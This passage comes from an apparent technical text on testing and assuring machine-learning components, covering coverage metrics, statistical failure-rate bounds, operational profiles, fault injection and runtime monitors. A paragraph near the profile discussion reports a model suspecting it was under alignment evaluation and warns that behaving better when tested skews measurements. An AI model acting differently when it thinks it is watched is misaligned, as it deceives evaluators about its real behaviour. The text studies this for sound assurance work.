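Once the search stops finding new faults, the team has to decide whether it has searched enough. In ordinary software, testers often use *structural coverage*, such as the share of program statements that the tests execute. A test cannot reveal a fault in a statement that it never runs. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced *neuron coverage*, which is based on the network's basic calculating units:

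$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

In three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. This suggested that parts of the networks had gone untested, but coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

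Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. Activating a new neuron may not exercise a distinct piece of functionality the way executing a new statement in a program does, because a network's behaviour can depend on the whole pattern of activity and on how strong each neuron's output is. Images without a low sun could activate every neuron in the sign detector and still not show how it handles backlit signs.

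Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage makes tests better. They modified two adversarial search methods to activate more neurons as well, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive relationship between coverage and defect detection, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. In experiments with eight models and three data sets, Yan and colleagues found no consistent relationship between coverage and model quality. Searches guided by coverage also tended to make larger and more visible changes to images than gradient searches did. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the work and confirmed that searches guided by coverage were less effective. An earlier short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks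 Could Be Misleading* (2019), suggested that coverage had seemed to work at first probably because the adversarial search that accompanied it had found the failures.

Later measures try to describe neurons' outputs more precisely, but they also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examined one called Neural Coverage, which is based on how widely the outputs vary. Adding tests can lower this score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, the score varied by up to 10%. The measure also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when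 to stop testing.

Most of this evidence concerns adversarial examples, and Kim and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly studied coverage with other kinds of fault. Some measure of coverage might still help to find natural failures, such as missed backlit signs. Until someone shows that it does, an assessor should give little weight to a high neuron coverage figure.

A more direct way to grade a test set is to plant faults and see whether the tests reveal them. In *mutation testing*, engineers create altered versions of a model, called mutants, for example by imitating common mistakes in its training. A test set detects a mutant if the test results reveal the alteration. Kim and colleagues created 101 mutants of an image classifier. The ordinary test images detected 44. Images that the researchers had pushed closer to the classifier's decision boundaries, without changing its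 answers, detected 46. Some mutants may behave almost exactly like the original, so detecting every mutant may be impossible. A larger problem is that nobody has a comprehensive collection of real faults to check whether the planted ones are typical.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures supports the claim that a program has no faults only if it would probably have found a fault had there been one. In the 1990s, the software researcher Jeffrey Voas and colleagues based an assessment method on this idea. They defined a program's *testability* as the probability that it fails a test if it contains a fault. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, refined the definition to the probability that the tester detects something wrong. A tester may overlook a failure, but may also notice a fault from the program's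 internal state when its output is correct.

Let $P_{ff}$ be the assessor's belief before testing that the component is fault-free, and let $h$ be the testability. A fault-free component passes every test, while a faulty one passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-h)^n$. After $n$ tests without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{fault-free} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{P_{ff}}{P_{ff} + (1-h)^n (1-P_{ff})}$$

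Suppose the assessor starts with a 10% belief that the component has no fault, and the component passes 5,000 tests. If each test had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a fault when one was present, the belief rises to 94%. If the chance was one in a million, the belief stays at about 10%.

Targeted tests do not have to follow the operational profile, as Bertolino and Strigini (1996) point out in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*. Testers can choose the inputs most likely to expose a fault, so passing targeted tests can be stronger evidence that a component has no faults than passing the same number of ordinary tests.

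Voas and colleagues expressed the result differently, as a confidence of $1-(1-h)^n$ that the program is fault-free. Bertolino and Strigini show why this confidence is not the probability that the program is fault-free. If 200 of 10,000 programs are fault-free and a series of tests gives 95% confidence, all 200 will pass, but so will about 5% of the 9,800 faulty programs, or about 490. A program that passes has about a 29% chance of being fault-free (200 in 690). An assessor who is told "95% confidence" should ask how likely the program was to be fault-free before the tests.

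A trustworthy value for $h$ is also hard to find, because $h$ describes how faults would behave if the component had any, and nobody can observe this while the component's faults, if any, are unknown. Planted faults give an estimate, but Bertolino and Strigini warn that real faults can be subtler. Debugging also tends to remove the faults that are easiest to find. The same tests are less likely to detect those that remain, so a value of $h$ measured early in a project will be too high later. Bertolino and Strigini concluded that nobody had a trustworthy way to measure testability, and doubted whether anyone ever would.

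If real faults in a neural network were as easy to detect as Kim and colleagues' mutants, the better test set would have a 46 in 101 chance of exposing them. A completely clean result would then raise a 10% belief that the network is fault-free to only about 17%.

Voas recommended designing software to be more likely to fail when it has a fault, which would make it more testable. Bertolino and Strigini object that any fault the tests miss would then cause more failures in use. They prefer to improve the tester's ability to notice problems. For the sign detector, a tester could record a warning whenever the network only just recognises a sign, even if its answer is correct.

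For most image networks, a gradient search nearly always finds some failure. A search that finds no failures is more realistic for a narrow claim, such as that a billing assistant never reveals one customer's account details to another. The developers could support that claim by running the same search on earlier versions with known leaks and reporting how many of those leaks it finds. Even then, any such search may miss a hidden trigger that causes failures only on very unusual inputs.

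## Estimating the failure rate from representative tests

Representative tests can bound a component's probability of failure on demand (pfd). Targeted tests can show that it fails when the sun is low, for example, but not how often it will fail in service. To calculate the bound, an assessor works out which demands the component will meet and how often, draws a random sample of them, judges the component's response to each, and counts the failures.

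### From the operational profile to a bound

Under Pai's requirement, the airport sign detector could fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. To test this, an assessor would first build an operational profile, using flight schedules, airport maps and weather records to work out how often aircraft approach each kind of sign in each kind of light. For a billing assistant, the assessor would build the profile from logs of earlier customer conversations.

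The assessor then draws approaches at random in those proportions, using footage the developers have not seen. The assessor has to set the number of tests in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the stated confidence too high. For each approach, someone decides whether the component confirmed the sign in time.

The last step is a calculation. Suppose the demands are independent and the component passes all $n$ tests. If its pfd were exactly $b$, the chance of this would be $(1-b)^n$, and if its pfd were higher, the chance would be lower. To claim with 95% confidence that the pfd is below $b$, the assessor needs enough tests to make that chance 5% or less:

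$$(1-b)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-b)}$$

For small $b$, this is close to $3/b$.

| Bound on the pfd | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (Zhao's billing service) | 119 | 182 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0002 (the sign detector) | 14,978 | 23,024 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A component can fail a test and still meet the bound, but it then needs more tests. For a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence, one failure raises the number of tests from about 3,000 to 4,700, and two raise it to 6,300. The assessor has to decide before testing how many failures to allow.

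### How much testing is possible

For products that run continuously, the same reasoning gives a testing time of about three divided by the permitted failure rate. Aircraft flight controls may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Showing that a car has at most one fatal event per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without one.

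*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, is the classic statement of this limit. It considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one. A good estimate would take even longer because it requires more than one failure.

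Simulation can shorten testing for some products. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, each of which takes a tenth of a second to test, could meet the same target in about 16 months of testing. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so simulation does not shorten their testing. The operator of a billing assistant can run thousands of test conversations at once. Finding realistic conversations and judging the answers is more likely to be difficult than running enough tests.

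Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993 by a Bayesian argument, which Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, summarises. Suppose the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, so that every rate is equally plausible, and the system then runs for a time $t_0$ without failing. The chance that it survives a further time $t$ is

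$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a year without failure, the system has only an even chance of surviving another year. A 95% chance would require 19 clean years.

Extrapolating a program's reliability from the trend in its failures during debugging is unlikely to get round the limit, because each further improvement takes more testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. On that trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the NASA target, and finding the last of them would take hundreds of thousands of years. Littlewood found diminishing returns in data from a command and control system, where the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood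 recommends counting only the failure-free tests since the last repair.

Testing for more modest targets is feasible. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain originally had to meet a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001. Its developers tested it intensively, but not with representative demands, so the results could not directly support a claim about its pfd. According to Littlewood, the experts' consensus was that all the evidence together justified only 0.001, which was enough after a review of the plant's wider safety case. Statistical testing on the scale needed for 0.0001 took place after licensing.

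### Tests that are not independent

Video breaks the assumption of independence because successive frames show nearly the same scene. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from one clip. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all the frames in a clip pass or fail together. For $n$ frames in clips of $m$ frames each, the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would carry the same information, is

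$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 30,000 frames come in clips of 100 with a correlation of 0.5 within each clip, they are equivalent to about 600 independent tests. If no frame fails, a tester who counts each frame as a separate test will claim an upper bound of 0.0001 on the failure rate, but 600 independent tests support only a bound of 0.005, fifty times higher.

Longer clips would barely increase the effective sample size. Taking ten frames from each of the same 300 clips gives an effective size of 545 with a tenth of the labelling work, and extra frames could never raise it above 600. The tester needs more clips, preferably from different days and places.

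The formula is exact for the precision of an average but only a guide for a run without failures. It also needs a value for $\rho$, which testers cannot estimate from such a run because correlation cannot be measured when all the outcomes are the same. They could estimate $\rho$ from an earlier version that did fail. Counting each clip as one demand is safer, and 300 clips without a failure then support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate per clip.

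Clips can also be correlated. For example, the sun is in the same place in every approach to the same runway on a clear evening. Conversations with a billing assistant share servers and documents, so one outdated price list could make hundreds of answers wrong. Zhao lists conversation history and shared service state among the causes of such dependence. Conservative Bayesian methods can set worst-case bounds when the strength of the correlation is unknown.

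### Mistakes in judging the outcomes

The number of failures an assessor counts also depends on the accuracy of the oracle that judges the outcomes. Let $p$ be the true pfd, $s$ the share of real failures that the oracle detects and $f$ the share of acceptable outcomes that it wrongly marks as failures. The expected share of marked outcomes is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

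Suppose a billing service fails severely in 1.8% of conversations. A model judge that detects 80% of these failures and wrongly marks 1% of good conversations will mark about 2.4% of all conversations as failures. The second formula gives the true rate, but only if the assessor knows the judge's error rates well. An assessor who believed that the judge wrongly marks 0.5% of good conversations would calculate a pfd of 2.4%, close to the permitted 2.5%.

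False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. At a true pfd of 0.0001, the same judge would raise about 125 false alarms for every real failure it found, so people would have to check every alarm, and they would still not see the failures the judge missed. If the judge detects 80% of failures and flags none during testing, the assessor needs about 3,740 clean tests instead of 3,000 to support a bound of 0.001. Checking the 80% detection rate requires known severe failures, which a reliable service seldom produces.

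Human labels can be wrong on the same inputs as the component. A person labelling a photograph taken facing a low sun may miss a sign that the network also misses. The label then matches the network's output, so the test counts a failure as a success.

Failure rates are also hard to estimate from vehicle records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that checks an automated car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. When the monitor allows a movement, later sensor data may show whether that was right. But if it makes the car brake and nothing dangerous happens, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on the simulation they use.

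Many logs record that a failure occurred but not what kind it was. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. With that breakdown, the ordinary method gives a 95% upper bound of about 13 missed dangers in 100,000 decisions. If the log recorded only that there were four failures, the bound could range from 6 in 100,000, if all four were false alarms, to 18, if all were missed dangers.

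Salako and Muhammad show that making cautious assumptions about the missing detail can still lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Developers who want to use operating data as evidence should therefore decide what to log before the vehicles go into service. The analysis assumes that the labels are correct and starts by treating decisions as independent, which Salako and Muhammad acknowledge is at best an approximation.

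### When the profile is wrong

Two careful testers can get different results from the same component if they choose different mixtures of demands. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their separate results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

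Weighting works only if the tests include every condition that matters. The pfd in use can differ from the pfd under the test profile by as much as the share of demands by which the two profiles differ. If 1% of real approaches are into a low sun and the tests include none, a detector that fails on all such approaches could pass 30,000 tests and still have a pfd of 0.01, a hundred times the bound that the formula gives. To support a bound of 0.0001, the assessor needs good evidence about conditions that make up only one demand in 10,000.

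Building the profile requires knowing how often each combination of conditions occurs. The stop-sign example from York had 1,728 combinations of rain, fog, glare and other conditions. Testing each equally often would be a sensible way to look for faults, but it would give a rare combination the same weight as an ordinary dry day. Estimating 1,728 separate frequencies is hard, and the number grows quickly as engineers add conditions.

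Wiesbrock proposes to reduce this work by specifying the frequency of each condition separately and then how the conditions depend on one another. Suppose half of all taxi operations take place in summer, half in winter, and 10% in snow. If an engineer specifies that snow falls only in winter, the model puts snow in 20% of winter operations. Treating season and snow as independent would wrongly put 5% of all operations in summer snow. Algorithms combine many such statements into one probability distribution, from which testers can draw cases. Testers can also use the distribution to reweight old results or to check whether the training data are balanced. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method by modelling the surroundings of an automatic train. Testers would still need to check the estimated frequencies against records from the line.

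With language models, testers must also decide which wordings belong in the profile, because customers can express the same demand in many ways. Zhao proposes measuring *local probabilistic robustness*, the probability that a service handles a task correctly when the wording varies but the meaning stays the same. The pfd is then an average over tasks and, within each task, over the wordings customers use. If testers write every billing dispute in clear, complete sentences, they may miss the failures that misspelt or angry messages cause.

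Rewording the same few tasks adds much less information than testing new ones. If testers write 30 versions of each of 100 disputes and the outcomes within a dispute have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 tests give about as much information as 194 independent ones. Repeating identical questions may add even less, since the best model in *Humanity's First Exam* got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Testers can usually estimate a pfd better by drawing 3,000 different conversations from the logs, each in the customer's own words.

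Even perfectly chosen demands may not be representative if the component can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured pfd will be too low.

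### Importance sampling

Random sampling spends most of its tests on easy, common demands. With *importance sampling*, testers choose difficult demands more often than they occur in use and then correct for having done so. If $P_{op}(x)$ is the probability of demand $x$ in use and $P_{test}(x)$ its probability in the tests, each failure counts with the weight $P_{op}(x)/P_{test}(x)$:

$$\widehat{\text{pfd}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_{op}(x_i)}{P_{test}(x_i)}\,O(x_i)$$

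where $O$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A demand that is fifty times as common in the tests as in use counts for one fiftieth. On average, the estimate equals the true pfd, provided that every demand on which the component could fail has some chance of selection. Zhao points out that a single test campaign can in this way both look for faults and estimate reliability.

Suppose that 1% of approaches are into a low sun and that the sign detector misses 5% of the signs on those approaches and no others, so its pfd is 0.0005. The table compares two ways of running 10,000 tests.

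| | Random sample | Half the tests into a low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Low-sun tests | about 100 | about 5,000 |
| Expected failures | 5 | 250 |
| Weight of each low-sun failure | 1 | 0.02 |
| Average estimate | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Typical error of the estimate | 0.00022 | 0.00003 |

A random sample would need about 50 times as many tests to be equally precise.

The gain from importance sampling depends on knowing where the failures are. In the second column, each test in ordinary light has a weight of 1.98, so a single unexpected failure there would raise the estimate by 0.0002, or 40%. Even if all 5,000 ordinary-light tests pass, the assessor can only conclude with 95% confidence that the pfd in ordinary light is below 0.0006, which is more than the whole estimate. Importance sampling therefore measures a known weakness well, but it can make an assessor overconfident about conditions the testers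 thought were safe.

Engineers also use the method to simulate rare traffic situations for automated vehicles. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods usually depend on validated simulations or models of traffic. If the assumed frequency of a situation is wrong, its weight is wrong by the same proportion.

### Weighting robustness by frequency of use

Robustness checks around sampled images can also contribute to an estimate of the pfd. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine them with the operational profile for networks that classify inputs. The assessor divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often real inputs fall into each cell, and measures what share of the inputs in the cell the network misclassifies. The estimate is

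$$\text{pfd} = \sum_i P_i\,u_i$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$ and $u_i$ is the share misclassified there.

A single counterexample in a cell shows only that the network is not robust there. Dong and colleagues want to know what fraction of the cell's inputs cause a failure, since it could be one in a million or half. They argue that robustness against every possible change is rarely achievable, and that users can accept a small enough probability of failure.

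If three cells receive 90%, 9% and 1% of inputs, with misclassified shares of 0.01%, 0.1% and 20%, the weighted sum is about 0.2%. A simple average, which ignores how often each cell occurs, would be 6.7%.

The method also reduces labelling work. Dong and colleagues make the cells small enough that inputs of different classes should not share one. Each cell then needs only one correct label, and a program can generate and score many variations without asking a person about each. If the classes are closer together than assumed, a cell could contain both a faint sign and a patch of glare that looks like one, and the label would be wrong for part of the cell.

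Dong and colleagues tried their methods on synthetic and benchmark data, a simulated underwater vehicle, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application. Their safety-case templates require developers to justify each step, including the profile and the division into cells. Images have far too many possible cells to examine them all, so the assessor has to sample cells and allow for the resulting uncertainty. The formula also needs a distribution of inputs within each cell. Random noise is easy to generate but may be quite different from the variations that a camera on a moving vehicle produces.

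### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A language model evaluated on a thousand queries may go on to answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to account for this difference in scale by estimating the probability that the model responds to each test query in a specified harmful way, instead of recording a pass or fail. These probabilities can be informative even if no harmful response appears in the evaluation.

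The forecast extrapolates from the highest scores. In a set of 1,000 queries, the researchers compare the score that marks the top 1% with the one that marks the top 0.1%. They extend the trend to the top 0.001%, which corresponds to the worst query in a deployment of 100,000. In a simplified example, if the score rises from one in a million at the top 1% to one in 100,000 at the top 0.1%, and keeps rising tenfold at each further level, it will reach one in 1,000 at the top 0.001%. The researchers forecast behaviours ranging from giving dangerous chemical information to seeking power. They found that the method worked well across deployments orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, but that forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of evaluation queries.

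*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model to reduce the error in such forecasts, using a measure called the *forecastability loss*. It also distinguishes several causes of error. Random variation in the evaluation scores typically makes the forecast too high. A trend that bends can make it too high or too low. If the evaluation lacks a rare kind of query, the forecast tends to be too low.

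The last error is the most troubling for a safety claim, because when scores on common queries contain little information about rare ones, no method that observes only the common queries can predict scores on the rare ones. An operator can use a forecast as a warning that failures will become more serious at scale, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence than the same number of representative tests.

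### Waymo and the school buses

A system can have a low average failure rate and still have a systematic fault. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said in a statement quoted in techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. At the time, it was preparing a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

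*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the fault. A car would stop or slow for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In some cases the software then classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The features that made cars give way like this already existed, but they began to cause the problem after a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users.

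The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between late September and mid-November 2025, and of no collisions. In an email to Waymo, Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, mentioned a letter that listed 19 incidents in Austin, Texas. The recall report does not give the number of times Waymo cars encountered stopped school buses, so these counts cannot show what share of those encounters the cars failed.

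A hypothetical calculation shows how such a fault could pass a representative test. Suppose one trip in 10,000 includes a stopped school bus and the car drives on illegally in half of those cases. The pfd per trip is then 0.00005. A random sample of 3,000 trips has an 86% chance of containing no such failure, and a sample of 30,000 has a 22% chance. A claim that fewer than one trip in 10,000 includes this failure would be true, even though the car fails in half of its encounters with stopped school buses. If the claim instead defined a demand as an encounter with a stopped school bus, five tests would have a 97% chance of exposing the fault. Assessors should therefore ask for separate bounds for rare situations in which a failure would be especially serious.

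Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, but incidents continued. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining cases in Austin from 12 and 14 January 2026, one of which involved a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo reported completing the work. The query is not a finding that the correction failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

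Other rare situations have led to recalls. A 2026 NHTSA notice covers cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and a second notice covers cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions in the first case and limited freeway driving in the second while it developed software remedies. Both measures reduce failures by changing the operational profile, but the fault stays in the software until Waymo installs the remedy.

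## Testing whether the whole product withstands component failures

Waymo's limits on weather and freeway driving kept its cars away from situations they handled badly. Engineers can also accept that a component will sometimes fail and design the rest of the product so that its failures do no harm. They use resilience tests to check whether the design works.

Testers first have to define an acceptable outcome for the product. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) does this for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers it. The reliability claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline, and the safety claim is that it never leaves the pavement. A single bad estimate does not necessarily violate either claim,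 because the aircraft moves only a little before the next estimate arrives.

The parts of a product that deal with component failures are its safeguards. Five kinds are common.

| Safeguard | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Rejects inputs unlike those in the training data | The input looks familiar, but the component still gets it wrong |
| Plausibility check | Compares an output with earlier outputs or with physical limits | The wrong output is plausible |
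| Redundant channel | Does the same job with a second sensor, program or model | Both channels fail on the same demand |
| Fallback | Hands control to a simpler system or brings the product to a stop | It starts too late, or stopping is itself dangerous |
| Human takeover | Relies on a pilot, driver or employee to step in | The person is not paying attention or has too little time |

A monitor can check the component's output or the whole product's state. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, point out that checking the product's state gives the component the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment. Intervening this late also leaves the fallback the least time to act.

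### Safeguard coverage

If $c$ is the safeguard coverage, the share of component failures that the rest of the product detects and handles, then

$$P(\text{product failure on a demand}) = \text{pfd} \times (1-c)$$

The formula counts only product failures that start in the component. A monitor that makes a car brake hard for no reason creates a new hazard, which needs its own estimate.

Coverage depends on both detecting a failure and handling it. If a monitor detects 95% of failures in time and the fallback handles 90% of those, coverage is 85.5%.

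Suppose the component fails once in 1,000 demands, the monitor catches 95% of the failures that testers inject, and the fallback always works. The product then appears to fail once in 20,000 demands. If the monitor catches only 60% of the component's natural failures, the product actually fails once in 2,500 demands, eight times as often.

The same monitor can produce both percentages. Imagine a pedestrian detector that fails in two ways: it loses a pedestrian it was tracking, or it never detects the pedestrian at all. A plausibility check catches every failure of the first kind and half of the second. If 90% of the injected failures are lost tracks, measured coverage is 95%. If only 20% of the natural failures are lost tracks, real coverage is 60%. In general,

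$$c = \sum_k w_k\, c_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of real failures that are of kind $k$ and $c_k$ is the coverage for that kind. Testers can measure each $c_k$ by injection, but they have to learn the weights from the component's real failures. The best injections are therefore recordings of failures from representative tests, which testers can replay through the whole product.

The number of injections also limits the claim. If the product handles all of 300 randomly chosen injections, the tester can claim at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence, using the same formula as for representative tests that produce no failures. The claim holds only for the mix of failures that the tester injected.

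Passing these tests shows that the product tolerates faults in the component, but not that the component is free of them. Because the tester injects the failures, a product whose detector fails on every tenth demand could pass the same tests as one whose detector never fails.

### Injecting wrong outputs

The simplest test replaces the component's output with a wrong one. Testers don't need to know why the component would fail, and they can repeat the same failure with different safeguards in place.

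*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which proposes a safety layer for autonomous vehicles, simulates a missed obstacle by recording what a learned driver does on an empty road and replaying those actions when there is an obstacle. Every design in the comparison faces the same error, so differences in outcome come from the safeguards. The researchers also check for excessive braking, because a car that stops for everything would pass a test that counted only collisions.

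Testers should record exactly which faults they injected. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes each fault by its type, activation condition, duration, severity and expected hazard. The faults are wrong high-level commands, and the researchers activate them near checkpoints and restricted zones, where a late response may leave no way to recover.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) show in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* how much the choice of injected errors matters. They simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, 8,695 times normally and 9,661 times with errors injected into its perception system's output. The errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 overall, but the effect varied widely.

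| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to normal runs |
|---|---|
| Objects appear 25° too far right | 7.23 |
| Objects appear 25° too far left | 0.81 (no clear effect) |
| First crossing car missed, or a phantom car based on it | 6.09 |
| Third crossing car missed, or a phantom car based on it | 0.24 |
| Information arrives 40 simulation cycles late | 3.00 |
| Information arrives 20 simulation cycles late | 0.65 (no clear effect) |

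A tester who injected mostly leftward errors would conclude that the car tolerates a badly aimed sensor. Errors about the third car made collisions rarer, which Nascimento and colleagues attribute to the timing of traffic in this scenario. But the same errors also reduced the average distance to the nearest car by 1.43 metres. Measuring safety margins can therefore reveal harm that collision counts miss.

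A product can survive an injected error even when no safeguard acts. Collisions were so rare in the normal runs that more than 95% of the runs with injected errors also ended without one. In many of those runs, there may have been no car in the way. To measure coverage, testers need to repeat the injections with the safeguards switched off, find the errors that cause harm, and count how many of those the safeguards stop.

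### Degrading the sensors and the computer

Injecting a component's outputs directly skips everything that happens before the output. Faults in the sensors or computer may also disable a safeguard that uses the same equipment, so testers have to introduce such faults at their source.

*FaultGene* (2026) describes tests of this kind for driving systems that run on real hardware in a simulated world. The tester delays the sensor data and treats data that arrive too late for the perception model as a dropped frame. The tester also changes a sensor's recorded position and angle to imitate a sensor that has been knocked out of alignment. Other tools flip bits in the processors and let the errors spread through later calculations.

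Bits can also flip in the memory that holds the network, for example because of cosmic radiation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues injected such errors into the network in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance product (*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, 2026). They flipped two bits at a time, because standard error-correcting memory repairs a single flip but not a double one. The network has over 53 billion possible double flips.

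When the researchers flipped bits chosen at random, none of 400 simulated drives ended in a collision. They then searched for the bits that most distorted the planned path and flipped them at a dangerous moment, such as when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. This time 85.5% of 400 drives ended in a collision. When they used the same kind of search but flipped the bits at a random moment, 80.5% of drives still ended in a collision, so the location of the flips mattered much more than their timing.

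The two results support different claims. With no collisions in 400 drives, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.75% of random double flips cause a collision in these scenarios. The 85.5% applies to flips that an attacker might choose or that chance will very rarely produce, so it is weak evidence of how often radiation will cause a crash. It does show that the rest of the simulated product could not cope with the worst errors. The simulation kept the corrupted network running, but standard memory can detect a double flip even though it can't repair it, so a car that reloaded its network after such a warning would have a further safeguard.

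### Presenting unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs test the component and its monitor together. A good monitor rejects the inputs that the component would get wrong and accepts the rest. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) stresses that needless interventions make the component less available, so testers have to measure how often the monitor wrongly rejects inputs as well as how often it wrongly accepts them.

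*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports three figures for each monitor. The *safety gain* reflects the errors the monitor prevents, the *residual hazard* reflects the errors that remain, and the *availability cost* reflects the good outputs the monitor discards. The test case is a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. Without a monitor, the network makes errors on about 20% of ordinary test images.

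On ordinary images, the best monitor was one that checks the network itself for signs of trouble. It improved safety about as much as the alternatives but reduced availability much less. On corrupted images it became less effective at finding the network's errors, because the corruption that disrupted the network also disrupted the monitor. A monitor that judged images independently of the network avoided this weakness but sometimes rejected images that the network handled well. The researchers suggest using the independent monitor first to remove clearly unfamiliar images, then the network-based monitor for the rest. An assessor who saw only the results on ordinary images would have chosen the monitor that was weaker on corrupted ones.

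*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) deals with the harder case in which an object detector misses an object even though its internal signals look normal. The paper's monitor compares the detector's internal description of an image with that of a general-purpose vision model. A large difference is a warning that the detector may have missed a safety-critical object.

Monitors can also check for implausible changes over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a perception network in 100 difficult scenarios. The network failed its safety requirement in 31 of them without any internal sign of error. A monitor called FAME detected 29 of the 31 failures and raised no false alarms in normal runs. In one case, it detected that a nearby pedestrian had disappeared from the network's output without leaving the monitored area.

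The network produced these failures itself, so they are better evidence of coverage than invented ones. But detecting 29 of the 31 shows only, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 81% in similar scenarios. An alarm also has to lead to a safe response, which needs a separate test.

### Removing the component and timing the recovery

The most drastic test is to remove the component altogether. For the airport sign detector, the tester switches it off while the aircraft is taxiing and checks that the crew know it is off. Freezing the output can be a harder test, because an old "no sign" result looks exactly like a new one.

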